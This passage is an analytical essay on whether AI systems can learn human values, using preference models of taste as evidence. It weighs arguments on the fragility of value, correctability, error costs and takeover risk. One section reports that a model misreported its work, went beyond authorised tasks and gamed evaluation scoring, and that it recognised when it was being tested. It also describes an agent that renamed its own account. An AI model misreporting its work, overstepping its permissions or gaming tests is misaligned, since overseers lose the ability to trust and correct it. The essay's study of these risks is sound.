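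Image generators don't help decide between these views, because a generator that only produces pictures has no way to interfere with the people who rate them. It also doesn't have much other behavior that could go wrong, although there is some evidence that training a language model on aesthetic preferences can change how it behaves elsewhere.

Complexity may also not be what makes motivation hard. One reconstruction of the pessimists' case treats training as a lottery over possible goals. Developers don't know how to steer the draw, and simple goals have better odds than complicated ones, so an AI is unlikely to end up with human values. But this argument would make simple values unlikely too. If a goal takes N bits to specify, a blind draw from all strings of that length has a 1 in 2^N chance of picking the right one. For N = 20, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text,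 the chance is already about one in a million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that developers can't steer. A pessimist who relies on that premise is worried about control, and would still be worried if human values were as simple as valuing only diamonds.

Learned taste shows that developers can steer what a network *computes*, even when the target is complicated. Whether they can steer what an AI *pursues* is a separate question, and a 2026 argument gives reasons to expect this to be harder. It starts from the mistakes and surprises that training data always contain. Skill tends to survive these, because nearly any task rewards it. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records and accidentally gave it Spanish Wikipedia, it would still end up knowing more than before. Good values don't have this advantage. If raters reward agreeable answers more than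 sincere ones, training favours a flatterer over a sincere model.

The argument also covers errors that remain after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge using this rule, the bridge fails in a simulated storm, which gives the model a reason to look for the error. Now suppose it has learned to be kind but also to make people depend on it. It may notice this about itself, but no calculation fails as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants, which includes having people depend on it. It might correct itself if it wanted above all to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to give it that desire.

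Errors of taste, like errors of value, don't cause practical failures that would expose them. If a preference model scores orange sunsets slightly too high, only people's responses to the pictures can reveal the mistake. A capable model therefore wouldn't correct its taste just by becoming better at other things. It might learn to predict people's reactions more accurately, since those are facts about the world, but knowing more about people's taste wouldn't change what it tries to produce.

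Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well end up with strange motives, but he disputes how much follows from this. Image classifiers are strange too. They can label an altered picture of a gorilla a school bus, which shows that they go wrong on some inputs. To predict a catastrophe, a pessimist also has to show that an AI will go wrong on the inputs that matter, and will do so by seizing power. Carlsmith sees Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a new version of the argument from fragility, with alien drives in place of the missing boredom. Both versions assume an AI that rules the world, and he would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and let people correct them. He knows of no argument that this willingness to be corrected is as fragile as value is supposed to be. He admits, though, that an AI with ambitious long-term goals would have a reason to resist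 correction, and that developers must find some way around this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

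The argument about skill and values predicts this pattern, in which the model's skill improved while its conduct got worse. The pattern is weaker evidence that the model knew what its users wanted and did something else. People can usually tell when an assistant has overstepped, but they would struggle to specify in advance where persistence becomes overstepping, so some of the model's mistakes may have been failures to learn a tacit preference. The inaccurate accounts are harder to explain that way, because the model doesn't need a subtle sense of users' wishes to know that they want a true report. A better test would be to ask the model, separately from the task, whether each action was within its permission, and compare its answers with what it did.

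OpenAI's planned fix suggests that it saw the problem as one of behaviour more than knowledge. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting, one of the two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra,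 was therefore still a weakness.

Independent tests by the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task, were more encouraging. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested. If GPT-6.1 Astra's failures support pessimism about conduct, this result must count against that pessimism. How much is uncertain, because OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, and such a model may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

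In the same tests, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 exploited the scoring 50.9 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. These models probably didn't understand so much less about what the tasks were for. It is more likely that their developers trained them differently. If so, models that know much the same about what people want can behave very differently.

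## The reply that mistakes of taste are cheap, visible and reversible

A preference model that picks the better of two pictures 98 times in 100 is a good model, because picking the worse one does almost no harm. Some critics accept that machines have learned taste this well but deny that the same accuracy would be enough elsewhere. A system that makes moral or political decisions could be right just as often and still do great harm if its mistakes hurt people, stay hidden for years or cause irreparable damage.

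David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, thought about decisions in general in these terms. He defined a decision as easy to correct if people can find out quickly and cheaply that it is a mistake, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can repair quickly and at little expense (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

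### Four properties of an error

Collingridge's definition contains four properties. *Cost* is how much harm an error does. *Visibility* is how easily the person judging can see the error. It is high when outputs have high *inspectability*, meaning a person can easily tell whether they are good by looking at them. *Delay* is the time between the decision and the first sign of harm. *Reversibility* is how much of the harm people can undo once they know about it.

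Here are three mistakes an AI model could make. An image generator makes a poor picture for a birthday card. A model advises a doctor not to tell a patient that she is dying, because the news would upset her, and the doctor follows the advice. A city adopts a model's road plan, which gives too much weight to drivers' time and too little to people without cars.

| | Poor picture | Wrong advice to the doctor | Bad road plan |
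|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few seconds | Weeks the patient would have spent differently | Health, money and free movement across a city |
| Visibility | Obvious to the user | Low, because the doctor sees a calm patient | Low at first, because drivers see shorter journeys |
| Delay | None | Weeks | Decades |
| Reversibility | Complete, since she can make another | Partial, since nobody can give the weeks back | Slow and expensive once homes and shops depend on the roads |

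The road plan concerns a *long-horizon value*, one whose fulfilment or violation shows only long after the decision that settled it. Delay matters because harm accumulates. Roughly,

total harm = harm per day × (days until someone notices + days needed to fix it) + harm that nobody can undo.

An error that does £1,000 of harm a day costs £2,000 if someone notices it after one day and takes another day to fix it. If nobody notices it for 20 years, it costs more than £7 million.

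How harmful, visible or reversible a mistake is depends more on the decision than on whether it concerns taste or morality. A city that dislikes its new concert hall may have to live with it for fifty years, while a student who gets bad moral advice from a chatbot about returning a borrowed book loses very little. The critics can still claim that most of the evidence for learned taste comes from cases where mistakes are harmless, such as pictures on a screen.

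People who make this reply can add that low stakes helped the learning itself. One critic of Grace's comparison between values and faces points out that today's image generators are the product of both their original training and many rounds of people finding and fixing mistakes in released systems. If so, their success is evidence that a machine can learn a value while people keep correcting it, but much weaker evidence that it would get the value right on the first attempt.

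### Recognising a face and recognising a good world

Ronny Fernandez thought well of Grace's essay but found an important disanalogy in it. People recognise faces almost perfectly, but they don't recognise good worlds that reliably. Anyone can see the mistake when a generator draws a face with three nostrils, but people may rate an AI's plan for a country's economy highly because they can't see what is wrong with it. A model that learns from their ratings will rate such plans highly too, and training an AI on the model's scores then rewards plans that only look good.

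In Fernandez's example, the task is to keep a diamond safe in a room, and the owner checks on it through a camera. If someone tapes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the owner sees what he would see if the diamond were still there, and he approves. Collecting more of his ratings doesn't help, because he gives the same rating whether or not the diamond is there. Extra ratings bring the model closer only to what people approve of, so it also learns their mistaken approvals more accurately. This counts against Grace's expectation that more data will shrink the distance between human values and an AI's values.

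In a debate with the critic about Grace's essay, Fernandez suggested giving a high score only to outcomes that people are confident are good, and a low score whenever they are unsure or disagree. The critic replied that an AI could propose outcomes that people would be confidently wrong about. Fernandez concluded that the problem was now how to find out what an AI knows about its own plans, including anything that would change people's ratings, rather than the complexity of human values. The critic thought fragility still mattered, because a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values may leave no chance to recover.

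Judgments of taste are in one way safer to rely on than judgments about whether a face is real. A viewer can mistake a generated face for a photograph of a real person, but if a good picture for her birthday card is just one she likes, she can't be wrong about whether a picture is good.

This advantage disappears when a work is judged by more than people's first response to it. A handsome chair may hurt after an hour. People who compare the opening pages of two novels can't see that one has a terrible ending. In both cases, a model trained on first responses could learn to produce things that please at first and disappoint later, which is Fernandez's problem on a small scale. The damage is small too, because the chair's owner finds out within the hour and can buy another.

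A moral mistake may go unnoticed because everyone who could notice it shares it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. He argues first that most other societies have been, and second that our practices could be horribly wrong in so many distinct ways that at least one of them may well be real, even if each seems unlikely. If there were 20 independent possibilities, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be 64 per cent.

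A model trained on present-day moral judgments would learn these mistakes, and reviewers from the same society would see nothing wrong. An optimist can fairly reply that people already act on them, so a model that copies them doesn't make things worse at first. The model would do so later if it kept future generations from acting on changed moral views.

### What a 2 per cent error rate means

Suppose that 2 per cent of a generator's pictures are bad and that the errors are independent. A user who asks for four pictures will almost always get at least one good one, because the probability that all four are bad is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

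Suppose that an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, makes 100 decisions with the same 2 per cent error rate, and that all of them take effect. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The agent has to get all 100 decisions right to avoid a mistake, whereas the user needs only one success in four. If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the errors before they take effect, only 0.1 per cent of decisions are uncaught errors, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent.

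This assumes that pictures fail independently, which is unrealistic when one flawed preference model has shaped every output. Suppose training against that model has left the generator drawing hands badly, so that every picture is bad for the 2 per cent of requests that involve hands. The user then gets four bad pictures 2 per cent of the time, 125,000 times as often as before, and asking for forty pictures wouldn't help.

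If an agent makes 100 decisions, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 87 per cent. If all 100 depend on one judgment with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, that chance falls to 2 per cent, but any error makes all 100 decisions wrong. The average number of errors is two in both cases. Two unfair refund decisions would probably do a company less harm than a small risk of treating every customer unfairly, but if a single error would be fatal, shared errors are safer. Shared errors also weaken review, because a reviewer with the same blind spot as the agent might let all 100 through.

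Evidence suggests that language models' errors do cluster, so an AI that fails a task once will often fail it again. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has AIs attempt the same software tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse its data and call the usual assumption that attempts are independent "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports their finding that 83 per cent of the sets of attempts at the same task were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent under independence.

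Asking a different AI helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. A model used to mark the others overrated those weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

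In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, although the best single model got 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All these questions have right answers, so the figures don't measure shared errors of taste or morals, but they are evidence against assuming that a second model will catch 95 per cent of the first one's mistakes.

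Review can also fail when the evidence is available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often review succeeds.

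One of their examples also shows why seeing a mistake is different from being able to undo it. An agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agents to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

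The figure of 87 per cent also assumes that the error rate stays constant during a task. Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), though he didn't claim that the rate was exactly constant. On this model, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, would produce the same pattern. The 87 per cent figure for an agent that makes 100 decisions is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real system.

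### How fast people can correct mistakes

Optimists can answer that most moral decisions are also small. People decide every day whether to refund a customer or how bluntly to criticise a colleague's work. Those affected by a bad decision can complain or appeal, and whoever made it can apologise. An AI that makes such decisions will make mistakes, but its developers can learn from them and retrain it.

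Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, makes this precise. Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that has the right values, within some constant times

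ρ × k × √T.

If the constant and ρ are 1 and k is 10, the loss after 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is at most 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. The system may behave badly for a while whenever its circumstances change, but retraining corrects it, and the average loss keeps shrinking.

The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them.

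He adds that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be dangerous. If safeguards broke every large change into thousands of tiny steps, and people couldn't understand what the AI was doing at each step, things could gradually get much worse without any single disaster. Low stakes therefore don't make up for mistakes that people can't see. This isn't a problem for most pictures, because a user can dislike the result without understanding how the generator works.

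Grace thinks that when the stakes are higher, the outcome depends on how fast people correct AI systems compared with how fast those systems gain influence, and she treats this as an empirical question. Suppose a flawed model makes 1 per cent of a country's lending decisions and its share doubles every year. If people fix the flaw in three months, the share will have reached only about 1.2 per cent. If they take three years, it will have reached 8 per cent, or 64 per cent if the share doubles every six months instead. Whether the same flaw becomes a nuisance or a national problem therefore depends on these two speeds, not on the accuracy of the original model.

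Correction may also become slower as influence grows. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Croy retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that they are hard to change. In the lending example, by the third year banks may have no staff left who can assess a loan without the model.

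Croy thinks the dilemma is too stark, because people can usually predict consequences to some degree. He also argues that making a decision easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how severe the mistakes will be. This favours slow, closely supervised use of AI where people have reason to fear severe mistakes, and much less caution where they don't, as with birthday cards.

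Genus and Stirling note that systems of many small units leave more options open than systems of a few large ones. Several competing AIs would fit this pattern, but having several would offer less protection than one might expect if they all made the same mistakes.

### An objective that nobody can revise

All four properties are worst when a powerful system pursues a single objective and people have little chance to revise it. An error in the objective then affects everything the system does. If the results look good for long enough, people will discover the error only when they can no longer do anything about it.

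In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees. Dishonest human employees may embezzle a little money, and their employer can replace them. With 100 billion AI employees that together are much more powerful than humans, the first clear sign of trouble may be that they have seized the means of replacing them. Eventually, he said, people will be unable to roll back the changes.

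Fernandez and his opponent disagreed about how low the error rate would have to be in such a world. Fernandez said he would be fairly happy if only one in a million uses of a superintelligence went wrong, since he had expected about 70 per cent of them to aim at a worthless future. His opponent would not be happy, because people will run many such systems many times. At one in a million, a million independent runs have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Fernandez's attitude is reasonable if people can recover from a failure, but if the first failure is permanent, what matters is the chance that one ever happens.

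A model of taste would be no safer in that position. If a system this powerful filled every street with the pictures a preference model scored highest, people who grew tired of them could not stop it. Image generators have never had such power. Users throw bad pictures away and developers retrain the generators, so nobody has had to find out how accurate a model of taste must be if it can't be corrected after it is deployed.

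## How much of human taste has been learned

Machines can predict much better than chance what large groups of people like, and sometimes better than a long list of stated criteria can. But they make many mistakes, and most of the evidence is about average taste rather than individual taste. Optimists and pessimists about AI both tend to assume that machines have learned taste, which is more than these measurements support.

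### Three models of the same choices

The largest measurement comes from Spangher and colleagues, whose dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. It covers 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, but no images. The judgments are decisions that people had already made for their own purposes, such as voting for a joke, accepting a conference paper or putting an article on a newspaper's homepage. This avoids the problem that asking people about their taste can change it. However, only 16 million of the judgments are individual records, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and other engagement.

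For most tasks, Spangher and colleagues built three models. The program model uses only what a computer program can check, such as how a story is divided into paragraphs. The criteria model adds standards written in words, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, these include whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. The trained model learns directly from the texts and the judgments, and can also use the criteria scores. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The articulability gap is the trained model's lead over the criteria model.

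This gap would mean little if the criteria were poor, so Spangher and colleagues searched hard for good ones. They used four automatic methods. In one, a language model reads texts that did well or badly and proposes what distinguishes them, then reads the cases its criteria got wrong and proposes more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

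They then estimated how much the criteria they had missed could add, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria already on the list, few are probably left. The estimate is

value of missing criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. For example, if the last round improved the model's score by 0.004 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the missing criteria could add at most 0.004 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.003.

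The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so one rare but powerful criterion could make its estimate too low. Spangher and colleagues tested this by applying the formula to only the first 30 points of each search and comparing the estimated limit with the later gains, which never exceeded it. In several tasks, however, the limit was above 0.05, so more searching could still narrow the gap.

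### What the scores mean

The scores are AUCs, short for "area under the curve". An AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen story that readers liked higher than a randomly chosen one they didn't, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post premises, others write stories in response, and readers vote on the stories. In predicting which stories do well, the criteria model has an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Guessing would give 0.5, so the stated criteria account for about 57 per cent (0.165/0.292) of the trained model's improvement over guessing.

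The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks:

| Task | Stated criteria | Best trained model | Share carried by stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Reddit stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of conference papers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of conference papers | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Conference papers picked for a spotlight talk | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
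| Votes for Reddit jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted answers to programming questions | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Very short stories on an annual best-of list | 0.605 | 0.593 | All of it |

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as misdirection did almost as well as direct training. For the best-of list, there is no gap between the two. But neither model predicts the editors' choices well, and the trained model had fewer than 1,600 stories to work with, so this result doesn't show that the editors can fully explain their choices. Expert selections were the hardest of all the judgments to predict, which matters if good taste means the considered judgment of experienced people and not the votes of a crowd.

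The percentages are also shares of what the trained model found, not of everything that makes people like a story. An AUC of 0.792 means that the model ranks about 21 of every 100 such pairs incorrectly. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because votes depend on luck and earlier votes as well as taste. But the model's AUC was still rising by roughly 0.03 with each doubling of the training data. At that rate, reaching 0.90 would take about twelve times as many stories, and nobody knows whether the rate would hold.

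Peer review lets us compare models with people, because each paper has several reviewers. Spangher and colleagues split each paper's reviews at random into two halves and found that the average recommendation in one half predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881. The best model, which read only the paper, reached 0.777. The comparison favors the reviewers, because the people who make the decision read their recommendations first, but the model probably still has room to improve.

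### How much of the gap is taste

A trained model can also do well by picking up cues that have nothing to do with quality. For the Reddit stories, Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues, including the number of blank lines and the use of short, broken paragraphs. They then subtracted the part of the trained model's score that these cues could predict. The AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which is still above the 0.665 from stated criteria. Measured against 0.737, stated criteria carry about 70 per cent of the signal instead of 57.

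Spangher and colleagues applied this test to 13 tasks. The trained model stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only three, which involved Reddit stories, citations and public comments on proposed regulations, and its lead on the public comments was within the noise.

The test is deliberately harsh, because it also removes real quality that goes with a cue. A longer story may be better partly because it has room to develop, and the subtraction removes credit for both the length and the development. Spangher and colleagues therefore treat the other ten results as uninformative, not as evidence that there is no gap. This is reasonable, but their claim to have found gaps in every field then depends on less strict comparisons.

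Conference acceptance decisions show why the strict test is still useful. The cues on that list included grammatical slips, unidiomatic English and whether the abstract linked to public code. Together they predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.690, slightly better than the stated criteria did. A model trained on these decisions may therefore have learned in part to mark down authors who aren't native English speakers. If reviewers do this, the model has correctly learned how they choose, but few of them would defend the habit as part of their taste.

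Part of the gap may also come from criteria that people can state but the language model couldn't apply. Two people looked for what texts with unusually large gaps had in common, and often named clear writing, a twist or novelty. People can easily say that a story should be original, but the language model applying the criteria reads one story at a time and may not know what the forum's other stories are like, whereas the trained model has learned from thousands of them. Spangher and colleagues count this kind of familiarity as part of what people absorb from a culture. That fairly describes how critics learn, but a gap that includes such familiarity is a poor measure of what people can't put into words.

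No expert wrote criteria specially for the study either, and a good editor might have produced better ones. Spangher and colleagues don't call the gap tacit knowledge, but one finding fits the idea that groups share unstated standards. Across 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment (a correlation of 0.46).

The Reddit result still matters for the argument from taste. A small model learned something about these stories from readers' votes that a language model applying 144 stated criteria missed, and the difference remains after a severe correction for irrelevant cues. So a machine can learn at least some preferences that are hard to state, although the result doesn't show that it has learned most of them.

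### Choosing by stated criteria

The gap also affects which texts a system selects. Spangher and colleagues had the criteria model and the trained model each pick one text from groups in which people had chosen a winner, such as several answers to one question. The trained model picked the winner more often in 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 6.1 percentage points for Reddit stories and 17.1 for citations. When the two models picked different papers in the citation task, the trained model chose the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria model did.

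They then tested the models on stories written by language models. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The scene had full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The trained model's top choice was a first-person story with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

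Over many prompts, the criteria model ranked the trained model's favourite at about the 70th percentile, while the trained model ranked the criteria model's favourite at only about the 60th. Selecting by stated criteria therefore seems to lose some of what people like but haven't stated, and selecting with the trained model seems to lose less of what they have stated. The students who explained their taste in posters and then chose a cat poster similarly satisfied their stated reasons at the expense of preferences they hadn't stated.

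This second result is weaker evidence that the trained model chooses well than the human choices in the first experiment. Nobody asked people which of the generated stories they preferred, so both models could be wrong about them. The trained model also had access to the criteria scores, so it is unsurprising that the stories it preferred scored fairly well. The comparison does show that the choice of model matters.

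### Popularity and judgment

Citations raise a different problem, because a model that predicted them perfectly might still not be predicting taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. Their model predicts which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations, given their titles and abstracts. They trained it on 720,341 such pairs.

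The larger of the two main models, with 30 billion parameters, was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the papers swapped places. The model scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in the training pairs, so it had learned more than the reputations of particular papers. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general OpenAI model not trained specifically for the task, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. Large language models may therefore learn to predict citations mostly from ordinary text, though GPT-5.4 may also have read about some of the older papers and how they were received.

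Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a citation count includes everyone who cites a paper, qualified or not. People cite papers because they are useful, famous or fashionable, and sometimes to criticise them. In one of their examples, the model favours a paper on an optimisation method because such methods stay relevant longer than ways of producing training data. This is shrewd reasoning about what other researchers will need, but someone could reason this way and still find the paper dull.

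CreativePreferences provides some evidence that popularity and expert judgment differ. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.47). A model could therefore learn to predict citations very well without learning much about what a prize committee admires.

### Shared and individual taste

How much a single model of taste can learn depends on how much people agree. Vessel and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, found that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about art and architecture. A single score per picture can therefore capture more of each person's preferences among landscapes than among paintings. A model's success with landscapes is weak evidence that it could learn taste in art.

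Professional training doesn't seem to remove disagreement. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten graphic designers, in two panels of five, judged posters, logos and other designs made by image generators. Each designer compared every pair among four versions of a design, on criteria such as typography and colour harmony.

Zhu and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people rank everything in the same order and averages 0 when they rank at random. Two people put a given pair in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2. For colour harmony τ was 0.103, so two designers agreed on about 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They agreed most, at about 61 per cent, on whether the text in a design was what the client had asked for. In existing datasets analysed the same way, agreement was 57 per cent for kinds of sushi, 61 per cent for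 films and 65 per cent for photo-style AI images.

Each designer's own comparisons, however, always fitted a single ranking of the four versions, which random choices would do only 24 times in 64. Some of the disagreement between designers is therefore probably personal taste and not carelessness. This evidence is limited because the designers made the comparisons in one sitting and continued until their ranking was settled. They may choose differently a month later.

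Majority votes among the designers rarely went in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that the designers shared one weak order of preference and didn't belong to rival camps. But two camps could produce the same pattern. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share its exact opposite, the three win every vote and no circle appears. A model trained on the majority would then learn the taste of three people and treat the other two's choices as errors.

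Existing models did badly at predicting the panel's majority. The best of nine, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images but agreed with the designers on only 54.3 per cent of pairs. Some vision-language models, which take text and images as input, were influenced by the images' positions. One chose the same position 87 per cent of the time when the two images were swapped. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices agreed with the designers on 61.1 per cent of pairs.

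They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1 per cent, which they describe as how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. That ceiling is too high, because their formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Five people choosing at random would score about 69 per cent on it. The votes themselves were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of pairs, four to one on 36.1 per cent and three to two on 46.6 per cent. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives

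0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

By this measure, the trained model predicts the panel about as well as another designer would. The comparison is approximate because the model had to match the majority of all five designers. The result favors the optimists more than Zhu and colleagues suggest, but the designers agreed so little that predicting as well as one of them is a low standard. To predict any one designer much better, a model would have to learn that designer's taste.

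### Close to the average

A model's ratings can be closer to most people's ratings than those people's are to each other, even if the model has learned nothing about any individual's taste. Suppose three people rate a photograph 3, 5 and 7 out of 9. Their ratings differ from each other by 2.7 points on average, but a model that always answers 5 is off by an average of only 1.3.

This helps to explain a result in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026). The study compared 511 people's ratings of 347 photographs with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all leading models in mid-2025. A person's rating was typically closer to the models' than to another person's, but closest to the human average. The models also rated the photographs about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people did, though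 their average ratings rose and fell with people's. The models received no information about individual raters, so the study doesn't show whether a model could learn one person's taste.

People and models also answered questions about emotions and bodily sensations. In both sets of answers, beauty was associated with more joy and less disgust. The models' answers also linked beauty with awe, but people's answers on average did not. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to report feeling something in the upper abdomen. The models' answers had no such pattern, and for many models, beauty was associated with less sensation in the hands and feet.

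The experiment doesn't test whether a machine without a body can learn this part of taste, because the models answered the same questions as people and weren't asked to predict what people would feel. Abe and colleagues point out that Anthropic has published training principles that discourage its models from implying that they have a body, which may have affected Claude's answers. People also marked their sensations on a drawing, while the models gave numbers for seven body parts. A model that gives strange answers about its own bodily sensations might still predict a person's answers well. The results are better evidence that a model doesn't reach its rating the way a person does.

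### When the average overrides the request

A reward model that has learned average taste can fail someone who wants something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. They then generated pictures from both versions and scored them with reward models, which often gave the conventionally attractive picture a higher score even when the prompt asked for the opposite. When one prompt asked for a dim street with a barely visible bus and a feeling of loneliness, HPSv3, a widely used reward model, gave 14.56 to the ordinary picture and 11.89 to the gloomy one.

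A conference poster on the same work, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (2026), reports a cleaner test. Guo and colleagues edited a picture of a face to show different emotions, then tested which version each model matched to a prompt for a negative emotion. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would have been wrong half the time. BLIP, an image-and-text model not trained on preferences, chose the angry face 96 per cent of the time, so HPSv3 probably didn't fail because anger is hard to recognise. It seems to have learned that people like happy faces and to give this more weight than the prompt.

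HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images typically score 10 to 15. If the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these scores, people would choose an image scoring 10 over *The Scream* more than 99 times in 100. Guo and colleagues don't call this a technical failure, because the model is doing what its makers trained it to do. Engineers build such models to compare AI images, and a famous painting's score is weak evidence of how well they do that. Many people might choose the polished picture in a quick comparison, but few would conclude that *The Scream* is the worse picture. The data don't capture this difference between a quick choice and a considered judgment.

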